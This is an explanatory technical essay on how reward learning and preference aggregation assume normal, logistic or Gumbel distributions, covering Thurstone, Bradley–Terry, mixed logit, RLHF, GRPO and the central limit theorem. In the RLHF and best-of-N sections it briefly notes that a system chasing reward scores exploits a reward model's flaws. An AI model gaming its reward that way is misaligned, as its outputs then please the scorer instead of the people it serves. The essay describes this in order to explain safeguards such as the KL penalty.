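# Distributional assumptions about human preferences in reward learning and preference aggregation

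## What does it mean to say that preferences have a distribution?

A distribution of preferences describes how often preferences of each direction and strength occur. The idea is central to both reward learning and preference aggregation. In reward learning, developers train an AI system (usually a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot) on human judgments of its outputs. Preference aggregation combines many people's judgments into one ranking, score or decision, as voting does. Both need assumptions about how judgments vary, because nobody can ask everyone about everything. Many of these assumptions use the normal distribution, a symmetric bell curve with a single peak and few extreme cases, or a closely related distribution.

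We can find out whether people's preferences really look like that by measuring them, but measurement alone can't settle how to combine them, because that is partly an ethical question.

### One result, several populations

Suppose 1,000 people each compare two answers to the same question, one blunt and one gentle, and 600 choose the gentle one. At least three different populations could produce this result. In the first, every person leans slightly towards gentleness and would pick the gentle answer six times out of ten. In the second, 600 people would choose the gentle answer every time and 400 never would. In the third, 200 people firmly want the gentle answer, while the other 800 have no preference and pick at random because the form doesn't allow ties.

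A developer should probably treat these populations differently. Always giving the gentle answer does little harm to the lukewarm people and none to the indifferent people, but if the camps are real, it lets down the same 400 people every time. Asking a million people instead of a thousand would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not help tell the populations apart. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove more generally in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that one forced choice from each anonymous person determines the overall lean, but not how much of the disagreement is lasting or how much of it comes from ties.

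Asking the same people twice helps distinguish the three populations. About 480 of the 1,000 lukewarm people would change their answer the second time, compared with 400 in the indifferent population and none in the two camps. Two people picked at random would disagree 48% of the time in all three. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between how often two different people disagree and how often people change their own answers measures the lasting differences between people. Adding a tie option then identifies those who are indifferent. They tested this only on synthetic data, and the proof assumes that the first answer doesn't influence the second. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will seem to have a firmer preference than they do. Lasting differences also may not be differences in values, because two people may interpret the task differently.

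With more than two options, pairwise comparisons can fail to determine the distribution of preferences even if each person's preferences never vary. Suppose half the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody puts B first. If the population is instead divided equally among all six possible rankings, every pair still splits evenly, but a third of the people put B first. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) states the general result that pairwise data cannot determine the share of people who favour each option.

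### Words for the shape of a distribution

Five people rate how much better they find the gentle answer, and their ratings are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13. We assume they all use the scale in the same way, which is a large assumption. The mean, which is the total divided by the number of people, is 4. The median, or middle value, is 2. The mode, or most common value, is 1. If the highest rating had been 103 instead of 13, the mean would rise to 22 and the median would still be 2.

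Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. For these five people it is 20.8, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 4.6. Skew is asymmetry. These values have a long tail on the right and none on the left, so the mean is above the median. In larger populations, "mode" also means any peak of the curve, and a distribution with several peaks is multimodal. For example, if one group clusters at −2 and another at +2, the distribution has two peaks, and its mean may be a value that nobody holds.

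The tails of a distribution are its far ends. A normal distribution has very thin tails: about one value in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the mean, and about one in 3.5 million lies more than five above it. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For example, if the chance of exceeding a value x is 1/x², then one case in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100, so a large enough sample will contain a few cases that can dominate its mean. Assuming a normal distribution rules out multiple peaks, skew and heavy tails. It also implies that the mean, median and mode coincide, and that the mean and variance determine everything else about the distribution.

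### From a person's judgment to a trained system

Utility is a number for how good an option is for a person, judged by that person's own preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern foundation in 1947. They showed that if someone can compare any two gambles, has no circular preferences, and meets two more technical conditions, then some utility function describes their choices, and they always choose the gamble with the higher expected utility. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training with human feedback, argues that essentially none of these conditions hold for the people who label training data. Their preferences drift while they work and depend on how the screen presents the choice. That is a good reason to treat utility as a modelling device, though it can still predict most choices when the conditions fail only in unusual cases.

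Developers cannot observe utilities, so they collect pairwise comparisons. An annotator, a person whose judgments serve as training or evaluation data, reads a prompt and two outputs and marks the better one. Some forms have a neutral middle option. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, as Lambert describes it, used an eight-point scale without one, so annotators had to favor one output. Most developers then reduce the graded judgment to "chosen" and "rejected", so "slightly better" and "far better" become the same label in training. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, also question whose preferences these are, asking whether professional annotators follow their written instructions or their own values.

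Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores an AI system's outputs. In the usual construction, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), they take a trained language model, which turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, and replace its last layer with one that computes a weighted sum of those numbers. That sum is the reward. Training then adjusts the model so that chosen outputs score above rejected ones, normally under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one option to another equal the difference between their scores. Only differences matter, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. The standard version also fits one scoring function to everybody's labels, as if all annotators shared the same preferences.

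The last stage gives the pipeline its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start from a language model that they have already trained on examples of good answers. It generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises

average reward − λ × KL divergence,

where KL divergence measures how far the system's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and λ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a system free to chase its scores will find the imperfections. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the system on the comparisons themselves, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

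### Four distributions that are easy to confuse

Somebody who says that "preferences are normally distributed" could mean a claim about any of four things along this pipeline.

| Distribution | What varies | What stays fixed | What a normal assumption claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice noise | One person's answers when the same comparison recurs | The person and both options | Momentary misjudgments go equally in both directions, and large ones are very rare |
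| Between-person distribution | Utility, from one person to another | The option | People cluster around one average, with no camps and few fanatics |
| Spread of reward scores | The score, from one output to another | The prompt, the language model and the reward model | Most outputs score near the average, and the best are only moderately better |
| Error of a learned reward | The gap between the learned score and the true one | The reward model | Overestimates and underestimates balance, and gross overestimates almost never occur |

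Choice noise and differences between people are the hardest pair to separate, because a normal model treats them the same way mathematically. A bell curve gives 60% if its centre is a quarter of a standard deviation on the gentle side of zero. That curve could describe 1,000 identical people whose perception varies from moment to moment, as in the Thurstone model of comparisons, or 1,000 people whose preferences are stable but differ from one another. If both kinds of variation are present, their variances add, and one answer per person is enough to estimate only the ratio of the mean to the combined standard deviation.

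Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use a model from economics that separates differences between people from noise in each person's choices. They give each person their own utility function and add fresh noise to every choice. When the differences between people are normally distributed, this is the Gaussian mixed logit, which they call the workhorse of the economics literature on varied preferences. The normal distribution is symmetric, and when utilities vary symmetrically around their average, whichever of two options the majority chooses also has the higher average utility. This may not hold when the distribution is skewed.

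The spread of reward scores describes variation among responses, not among people. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-$N$* (2026) defines it by fixing a prompt, drawing many responses from a language model and scoring each one, so two peaks in that histogram are not evidence that the public is divided. The measured shapes vary. *BEACON* (2025) treats an approximately normal spread as the common case for a single prompt, with occasional exceptions. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reports two peaks, each roughly normal, across three reward models; its published examples use 1,024 responses to each of nine school mathematics problems. The paper suggests that Bradley–Terry training may push responses into a preferred and a rejected cluster, though a simpler possibility is that some of the answers are right and others wrong.

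The shape of the distribution matters because developers often generate many responses and keep the one with the highest score. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9, so generating more responses soon raises the top score very little. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) bases its theory on independent normal rewards and leaves more general distributions to future work.

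The error of a learned reward is harder to study because nobody can observe the true reward. In the same work, Aouad and colleagues treated a large reward model as the true reward, trained smaller models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons, and scored the same responses with both. "Error" can mean how much the fitted scores would vary if developers collected their comparisons afresh many times. Liu and colleagues set out the classical result that, if the assumed model of choice is correct, these scores are nearly normally distributed around the right values, with a spread inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. "Error" can also mean how far one finished reward model is off on each of the outputs it might score, and those errors need not be normally distributed.

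A system runs into those errors when it searches for high scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) examined 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct responses had the higher mean score, but the scores of wrong ones were often more spread out, so a reward model can be right on average and still give its highest scores to wrong answers. The study covered only problems with checkable answers.

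### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Average utility, the mean of people's utilities for an option, requires a common scale, which can't be inferred from their choices. In the example of the two firm camps, if each of the 600 gains 1 unit of utility from the gentle answer and each of the 400 loses 3, the average change is −0.6, so the blunt answer is better on average although the majority votes against it. Measuring the 400's utilities in units three times as large changes nobody's choices, in this comparison or any other, but each of the 400 now loses 1, the average becomes +0.2, and the gentle answer is better on average.

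Choices between gambles can show how strong one person's preferences are relative to each other. If Ana is indifferent between getting the gentle answer for sure and a lottery with a 90% chance of her ideal answer and a 10% chance of the blunt one, then the gentle answer lies nine-tenths of the way from blunt to ideal on her utility scale. Ben can build a scale in the same way. But under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the zero and unit of each scale are arbitrary, so no lottery that Ana accepts or refuses can show whether her step from blunt to ideal is larger than Ben's.

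People who care more may answer more consistently, but consistency also has other causes. *The Sign Estimator*, by Aouad and colleagues, in effect treats consistency as a measure of how much people care, because it gives everyone the same amount of noise and assumes that one reference option is worth zero to all. Some of the models that Liu and colleagues survey instead multiply the difference in reward by a consistency parameter for each annotator, so choices depend only on the product. If both quantities can differ from person to person, someone who picks the gentle answer 73% of the time may be a careful annotator with a mild preference (a reward difference of 1 and a consistency of 1) or a careless one with a strong preference (a reward difference of 10 and a consistency of 0.1).

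Avoiding comparisons of preference strength between people also creates a problem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings alone can satisfy a short list of apparently modest fairness conditions. Lambert and colleagues point to John Harsanyi's reply, which is to assume that utilities are comparable between people. That assumption still requires a way to compare them. One convention sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1, which gives a person who barely minds which answer they get as much weight as a person who minds a great deal.

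## Where do reward models and aggregation methods assume a normal distribution?

The Thurstone model, an older account of comparisons, explicitly assumes a normal distribution, as do models from economics and psychology that give each person their own preferences. Reward model training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives almost the same results as Thurstone's but uses the logistic distribution, a similar bell-shaped curve. It uses this distribution to describe noise in people's judgments rather than differences between people.

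### Thurstone's model

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that someone who compares the same two objects several times, such as two handwriting samples, won't always prefer the same one. He inferred that the impression an object makes on a person fluctuates, and that the person picks whichever object makes the stronger impression at the time.

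Suppose answer A makes an average impression of S₁, with a standard deviation of σ₁, and answer B an average impression of S₂, with a standard deviation of σ₂. The two may fluctuate together, for example because a generous mood makes both answers look better, so let r be the correlation between them. If the impressions follow a joint normal distribution, their difference is normal too, with mean S₁ − S₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂. The person prefers A whenever the difference is positive, so

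P(A over B) = Φ( (S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below z. Thurstone ran this backwards to measure the gap between two objects. If A wins 75% of the time, then z is 0.67, because 75% of the distribution lies below that point, and S₁ − S₂ is 0.67 times the square root.

In this general form the problem has no solution, because every new pair of objects brings one new win rate but also a new unknown correlation. Thurstone therefore assumed the same correlation for every pair. That leaves 2n − 1 unknowns for n objects, and at least five objects are necessary to find them. He then simplified further in stages. His Case III sets the correlation to zero, and Case V also gives every object the same standard deviation. With that standard deviation as the unit of measurement, the formula shrinks to

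S₁ − S₂ = √2 × z,

so a 75% win rate means a gap of 0.95. Later statisticians usually compare this version with Bradley–Terry. Thurstone himself recommended it only for coarse measurement, and warned against assuming equal standard deviations without an experimental test.

Thurstone did not think he was assuming a normal distribution within one person. There is no independent measure of how good handwriting looks, so he defined the scale as whatever spacing of the objects makes one person's impressions normally distributed. The definition can still fail, because a spacing that makes the impressions of one object normal must also do so for neighbouring objects. He claimed that a rectangular distribution would fit experimental data badly, and suggested that researchers try triangular and other shapes.

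Thurstone accepted that normality is a real assumption when each person in a group judges a pair once, but he considered it safe "if the group is not split in some curious way with prejudices". Yet in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he applied Case V to a group's judgments of nationalities, a subject on which prejudice could easily split people. *Paired Comparisons Modeling using t-Distribution with Bayesian Analysis* (2020) still mixes the group and single-observer readings of his model. It lists a normal distribution of preferences "in population" among his main points, although his basic law concerns a single observer.

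### From Gumbel noise to Bradley–Terry

The Bradley–Terry model gives every option a positive strength, and an option of strength v₁ beats one of strength v₂ with probability v₁/(v₁ + v₂). An option of strength 3 therefore beats one of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Ernst Zermelo devised the model for chess players in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The score r that a reward model learns is the logarithm of the strength.

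*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen derivations of the model, many of them unrelated to psychology. For example, the model follows if the options' win counts contain all the information in the data about their strengths.

It also follows from Thurstone's idea of fluctuating impressions if the noise has a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one. The Gumbel distribution has a longer tail on the right, and statisticians use it to model the largest of many random values. The chance that a Gumbel variable falls below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) gives a short proof, credited to Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley.

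The proof becomes easy to picture with two alarm clocks that ring at random. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the waiting times until each clock rings, if both ring once a minute on average. The negative logarithm of such a waiting time has exactly the Gumbel distribution, so the impressions of A and B are r₁ − log Y₁ and r₂ − log Y₂. The person prefers A if the first is larger. Taking exponentials of both sides turns this condition into v₁/Y₁ > v₂/Y₂, which is the same as Y₁/v₁ < Y₂/v₂. Dividing a waiting time by v is like speeding up the clock so that it rings v times a minute. A therefore wins if its clock rings first, and the chance of that is A's share of the combined rate:

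P(A over B) = v₁/(v₁ + v₂) = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

The last expression is the logistic curve, so the difference between two independent Gumbel variables has a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution, even though each variable is skewed.

Bradley–Terry is also linked to the normal distribution through entropy. Among all distributions with a given mean and variance, the normal has the highest entropy, so it adds the least information beyond those two numbers. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out that Bradley–Terry similarly has the highest entropy among models of comparisons that give each option a fixed average score. They suggest that its role for comparisons is similar to the normal distribution's role elsewhere. This makes Bradley–Terry a sensible default when only the averages are known, but it isn't evidence that people choose the way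 the model describes.

### One reward for everybody

Reward models for language systems replace the list of scores with a function. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, write the standard assumption as

U(x, y) = r(x, y) + ε,

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the learned reward and ε is fresh Gumbel noise. Nothing in this equation refers to the person who is judging. So standard Bradley–Terry does not claim that people's values are normally distributed. It gives everyone the same reward and treats any disagreement as noise.

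When 600 people choose the gentle answer and 400 choose the blunt one, the model scores the gentle answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The gap is the same whether all 1,000 people have weak preferences or they split into two groups with strong, opposing ones. According to the *Variance-aware* paper, the model represents disagreement as a smaller margin between the two rewards. Many developers discard even this information by replacing several people's votes with a single majority label, which makes a 600–400 vote and a 990–10 vote look identical in the training data.

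Even if every annotator has a personal ε for each answer, the model can't represent camps, because the noise on one answer is independent of the noise on the next. Someone who likes one gentle answer unusually well is no more likely than anyone else to like another. In a population of two firm camps, a person who chooses the gentle answer in one comparison will also choose it in the next, but under Bradley–Terry the chance of that stays at 60%.

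*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating each response's quality as a random variable with its own distribution. Bradley–Terry is then the special case in which that distribution is a single-peaked Gumbel with a fixed shape, so it can't describe a response that some people love and others hate. Some newer reward models also learn a variance for each response, but their normal distributions still have only one peak.

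Replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise of equal variance would not help either, because both models give each option a single score. Under either model, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. A divided population can break this rule. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The best fit under either model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. With ten answers, a model with one score per answer has only nine free parameters to fit 45 pairwise win rates.

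### How different are the two curves?

A 75% win rate implies a score gap of 1.10 under the logistic curve and 0.67 standard deviations of the difference under the normal curve. Because the units differ, the growth in the gap is a more useful comparison. To win 99% of the time instead of 75%, an option needs a lead 4.18 times as large under the logistic curve and 3.45 times as large under the normal curve. The logistic curve has longer tails, but they shrink exponentially, so they are not heavy. The paper on t-distributions mentions a rival model, which Abbas and Aslam proposed in 2009, that uses the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.

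The curves also differ in the win rate they predict for A over C when A beats B as often as B beats C. The Laplace curve in the table below has a sharp peak, and Yellott shows that it corresponds to a model of choice that Dawkins proposed in 1969.

| Curve for the difference | Gap for 99% divided by gap for 75% | A over C, if both links are 75% | A over C, if both links are 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
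| Normal (Thurstone) | 3.45 | 91.1% | 99.5% |
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 4.18 | 90.0% | 98.8% |
| Laplace (Dawkins) | 5.64 | 87.5% | 98.0% |
| Cauchy | 31.8 | 85.2% | 94.9% |

A researcher would need almost 3,000 comparisons of A with C to tell 91.1% from 90.0% with reasonable confidence, even if the other two win rates were known exactly. So it is unsurprising that Hamilton and colleagues describe fitted Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models as usually very similar, citing Stern's *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992), among other work. Yellott likewise notes that the normal, logistic and Laplace versions all fit Dawkins's own data very well.

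People therefore tend to choose whichever of the two is more convenient. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), a paper on software for behavioural research, adopts Bradley–Terry because it gives nearly the same estimates as Thurstone's Case V, has more extensions and is easier to compute. The logistic curve has a simple formula, whereas Φ requires numerical approximation.

Still, the tails can matter when labels contain mistakes. Training usually penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each label. If an annotator accidentally clicks the wrong answer when the true gap is 10 on the logistic scale, the penalty is about 10 under the logistic curve and about 22 under a normal curve scaled to agree with it at 75%. A few such mistakes on obvious cases would therefore distort scores more under normal noise.

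Stern's *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (1990) puts Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model in one family. Each side in a contest scores points at random, at its own average rate, and the first to reach r points wins. If r is 1, the contest is the alarm-clock race, which gives Bradley–Terry. As r grows without limit, the family approaches Thurstone's model. Values of r in between give intermediate curves, so the two models are not really opposed theories of the mind.

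### When can data reveal the shape of the noise?

With unlimited data, even small differences between curves could be detected. Yellott studied this case, assuming that the noise on each option is independent and has the same distribution. Pairwise comparisons would then determine the curve for the difference in noise between two options, apart from its scale, so they could distinguish Thurstone's model from Bradley–Terry.

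The distribution of the difference in noise between two options does not always determine the noise on each option. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that a normal difference can come only from normal noise. But a logistic difference can come from Gumbel noise or from other distributions, though Yellott thought the known alternative too contrived to use in a theory of choice.

Choices among three options remove that ambiguity. Bradley–Terry extends to larger sets by making the chance of choosing an option proportional to its strength, and Gumbel noise is the only independent noise that reproduces this rule for three options. Yellott conjectured that choices among three options would identify every other noise distribution too, but refuted this in a later note with a counterexample. If the noise on different options can be correlated, choices can't identify its distribution at all.

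He also offered a reason why someone might expect Gumbel noise. A person choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk should presumably have the same chance of ending up with coffee if offered ten identical servings of each drink instead. Under Thurstone's assumptions, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. With independent normal noise, the best impression among identical servings varies less as their number grows, so the drink with the highest average value is chosen more often.

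The argument is less persuasive when only one option has a duplicate. Suppose a blunt answer and a gentle answer each win half the time, and a developer adds a paraphrase of the gentle one. The extended Bradley–Terry rule gives each of the three answers a third of the choices, which raises the gentle answers' combined share from a half to two-thirds. But if half of the people choosing firmly prefer bluntness and the other half firmly prefer gentleness, the blunt answer would still get half the choices, and the two gentle answers would split the rest. Economists call this the red bus–blue bus problem, after an example in which a commuter's chance of driving to work should not fall because the bus company paints some of its buses blue.

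### Normal distributions of people

The mixed logit model avoids this problem by letting people differ. Each person has a list of weights, β, for the features of the options, such as gentleness, length or price. Given those weights, the person chooses according to the extended Bradley–Terry rule. The probability of a choice in the whole population is the average over everyone's weights:

P(i) = ∫ [exp(β·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·xⱼ)] f(β) dβ,

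where xᵢ lists the features of option i, β·xᵢ is their weighted sum, and f is the distribution of weights across people. This integral usually has no simple formula, so researchers draw many values of β at random from f, calculate the choice probabilities for each and take the mean. A person who values gentleness will like both the gentle answer and its paraphrase, so the paraphrase draws most of its support from the answer it resembles.

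Here the normal distribution describes variation among people. According to Kenneth Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, researchers commonly use a normal distribution for f, or a lognormal one for a weight that should have the same sign for everyone. For example, a normal distribution of price weights with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1 implies that 16% of people would rather pay more for the same thing.

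McFadden and Train proved in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (2000) that, under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate any random-utility model as closely as one likes. In a random-utility model, people choose the option with the highest utility, and part of that utility looks random to the researcher. The proof requires freedom to choose both the features and the mixing distribution f, so the guarantee no longer applies if the researcher insists on a normal f.

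Suppose half the population has a weight of +3 on gentleness and the other half has a weight of −3. If two answers differ by one unit of gentleness, each person chooses the one their half prefers about 95% of the time. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance peaks at zero, so the most common weight in the model is one that means indifference to gentleness. The model also places 26% of people within one unit of zero, although nobody in the real population is in that range. It may predict the overall vote well and still be wrong about almost every individual.

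Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) made a similar assumption in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, which models answers from the Moral Machine, an online collection of dilemmas involving self-driving cars. The model describes each outcome by abstract features, such as the age of the people at risk, and gives each respondent a weight for every feature. A logistic function converts the difference between the two outcomes' weighted sums into the probability that the respondent chooses one over the other. Each respondent's weights come from a multivariate normal distribution centred on the average for their group. The distribution's covariances describe which weights tend to vary together, for example whether people who care more about saving children also care more about saving the larger number.

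This hierarchy helps because each person answers only a few dilemmas. In a simplified version with one weight, suppose someone's own answers put them 5 units above the group average, the error variance of that estimate is 4, and the variance between people is 1. Under the normal assumption, the best estimate moves only 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the way from the group average to the person's own answers, which puts them 1 unit above average. This correction reduces the typical error if people cluster around the average, but if the group consists of two camps, it pulls each person's estimate away from their camp and towards a middle position that nobody holds. More answers per person would weaken the pull, because the error variance would fall.

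Kim and colleagues use the model to infer both individual values and the shared values of a group. If somebody then programs cars to follow the group average, that average determines how the cars behave as well as describing what the group values.

### Standardised rewards

Developers often standardise rewards before using them to train a language model, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does this separately for every prompt. Shao and colleagues introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The language model generates a group of answers to a prompt, and the algorithm replaces each answer's reward with

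(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

It then makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. The result doesn't depend on the zero point or the unit of the rewards.

The calculation doesn't assume a normal distribution, although it resembles the one used with normal tables. Any finite group of rewards has a mean and a standard deviation, so one can standardise the rewards unless they are all equal. Standardising doesn't change the shape of the distribution, so a histogram with two peaks still has two peaks afterwards. If four out of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0, the standardised rewards are +1 and −1. If only one is correct, it receives +2.65 and the others −0.38. These rewards are far from normally distributed, but the mean alone describes them completely because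 it is the share of correct answers.

Standardisation does assume that the mean and standard deviation summarise the scores reasonably well. Suppose five answers receive rewards of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13. After standardisation, the answer with a reward of 3 is 0.44 ahead of the answers with a reward of 1. If the highest reward were 103 instead, that lead would shrink to 0.05, while the top answer's standardised score would rise only from 1.97 to 2.00. One extreme score can therefore remove most of the training signal that distinguishes the other answers.

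Reading a standardised score as a measure of rarity does require assuming a normal distribution. In a normal distribution, only 2.3% of values are more than two standard deviations above the mean, but in the example with 103, one answer in five is exactly two standard deviations above it.

Developers can also standardise a reward model once, over many prompts. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) did so in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, rescaling rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This makes the effect of λ, the weight on KL divergence, more consistent, since the same λ penalises divergence mildly if rewards vary by hundreds of points and severely if they vary by hundredths. Standardising each person's ratings uses the same arithmetic, but it also determines how much that person's strong preferences count relative to other people's.

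## What does the central limit theorem justify, and what does it not?

The central limit theorem is the usual reason for expecting a bell curve. Under certain conditions, the average of many random values is approximately normally distributed, even if the values themselves are not. This justifies normal error bars around the average opinion in a survey, but it doesn't imply that the opinions themselves are normally distributed. That would follow only if each person's opinion were the sum of many small, independent influences, which is doubtful.

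### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose a researcher draws n people at random and measures how much better each finds a gentle answer than a blunt one. The population has a mean of μ and a finite variance of σ². The simplest version of the theorem requires the measurements to come from the same distribution and to be independent, so that one person's answer gives no information about another's. As n grows, the distribution of

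(sample mean − μ) / (σ/√n)

approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The quantity σ/√n is the standard error, which measures how far the sample mean typically lands from the true mean. In a large enough survey, the sample mean has about a 95% chance of landing within two standard errors of μ.

Convergence can be quick. In *Why are Normal Distributions Normal?*, Aidan Lyon adds independent variables that are each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The sum of only four is already close to a bell curve. An extreme total requires all four values to be extreme in the same direction, while many combinations produce a total near zero.

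In the early 1920s Jarl Waldemar Lindeberg showed that the variables don't need to have the same distribution. His condition is that the share of the total variance that comes from extreme values must shrink to zero as the number of variables grows. A value is extreme if its distance from its variable's mean is large even compared with the standard deviation of the whole sum. Each variable's own variance must therefore be small compared with the total. Some versions of the theorem also allow the variables to depend on each other a little. According to the notebook entry *Central Limit Theorem(s)*, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, the correlations can't be so strong that a fluctuation in one term permanently shifts all the others.

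### An average position that almost nobody holds

Suppose half of a population has preferences centred on +2, in favour of gentle answers, and the other half has preferences centred on −2, in favour of blunt ones. Within each half, preferences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The population mean is 0. The variance is 4 from the distance between the halves plus 0.25 from the differences within them, so the standard deviation is √4.25, or about 2.06.

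With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is 2.06/√1,000, or 0.065. If the sample mean is 0, a valid 95% confidence interval for the population mean runs from about −0.13 to +0.13. Only about 0.1% of people are within 0.5 of the mean, because anyone that close is at least three standard deviations from the centre of their own camp. The survey will probably include one or two of them. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would put 19% of the population within 0.5 of the mean.

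Most of the uncertainty about the mean comes from how many members of each camp happen to be in the sample. If the survey reaches 516 people from one camp and 484 from the other, the mean moves by 0.064, or about one standard error. Surveying a million people would reduce the standard error to 0.002, but the histogram of their positions would still have two peaks, because a large sample reproduces the shape of the population. The bell curve would appear only if the researcher repeated the whole survey many times and plotted the means.

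### How many respondents are enough?

A common rule of thumb is that 30 observations are enough for the normal approximation, but no single number works for every population. The Berry–Esseen theorem, from the early 1940s, limits the error at any sample size:

largest error ≤ C × β/√n.

The error is the largest gap, across all thresholds, between the true probability that the standardised mean falls below the threshold and the probability under a normal distribution. β is the average of |x − μ|³ divided by σ³. It is at least 1, and rare extreme values make it larger.

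The constant C works for every distribution with a finite β. *On the absolute constants in the Berry-Esseen type inequalities* (2011) reduced it to 0.4748, and *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) uses 0.4690. Carl-Gustav Esseen had already shown that no value below about 0.4097 can work. The 2026 paper proves that Esseen's lower limit is valid for large enough samples, but the proof requires a sample size above e raised to the power 10¹⁷, so practical work still needs the larger constant.

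For the two camps β is only 1.08, so with 1,000 respondents the normal approximation is off by at most 1.6 percentage points. The bound is much weaker when a few people hold extreme positions. If one person in 100 has a value of 100 and everybody else has 0, β is 9.9, and with 100 respondents the bound is 46 percentage points, which is almost useless. The large bound reflects a real problem, because about 37% of such samples would include nobody with a value of 100. The researcher would then estimate a mean of 0 with a standard error of 0, although the true mean is 1. Robust averages, which limit the influence of extreme values, vary less from sample to sample but generally estimate something other than the mean.

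The bound is also too loose to help with very rare events. For the two camps, the survey needs about three trillion respondents before the bound falls to one in 3.5 million, the normal chance of landing more than five standard deviations above the mean. A researcher therefore needs far fewer respondents to trust a 95% interval than to trust a claim about a one-in-a-million error.

### Respondents who resemble one another

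People from the same country share a language, schools and news, so their answers tend to be correlated. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances between every pair. If every pair of respondents has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Dividing n by the second factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent people whose average would be equally precise. For 100 people from one country with a correlation of 0.1, that is 100/10.9, or about 9. Adding 900 more people from the same country would raise it only to 9.9, and it could not exceed 10 however many were added.

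Spreading the survey over more countries helps much more. A thousand people from ten randomly chosen countries, 100 from each, count as about 92 independent people. If they come from 100 countries, ten from each, they count as about 526. The formula also applies when one annotator supplies many judgments.

The effective sample size depends on which population's average the researcher wants to estimate. If 100 people are chosen at random from one country to estimate the average for humanity, their national culture shifts all their answers away from that average together, and surveying more people from the same country won't correct this. If the aim is to estimate that country's average, the shared culture is part of what the researcher is measuring, and the effective sample size is 100.

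### The argument from many small causes

An older argument applies the theorem to each person instead of to the survey. In the 1840s the astronomer Adolphe Quetelet noticed that the chest measurements of several thousand Scottish soldiers roughly followed the curve astronomers used for errors of observation. He treated differences between people rather like errors around an ideal average man. Francis Galton, who studied heredity, later built a device in which pellets fall through rows of pins, bounce left or right at each one, and pile up at the bottom in the shape of a bell.

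The same reasoning can apply to preferences. Suppose 100 independent influences, such as a teacher, a friend or a rude doctor, each move a person's taste for gentle answers up or down by 0.1. The total has a standard deviation of 1. Most people get a mixture and end up near the middle. To reach +4, a person needs at least 70 of the 100 influences to push upwards, which happens to about one person in 25,000. This argument doesn't require knowing what the influences are or how each is distributed.

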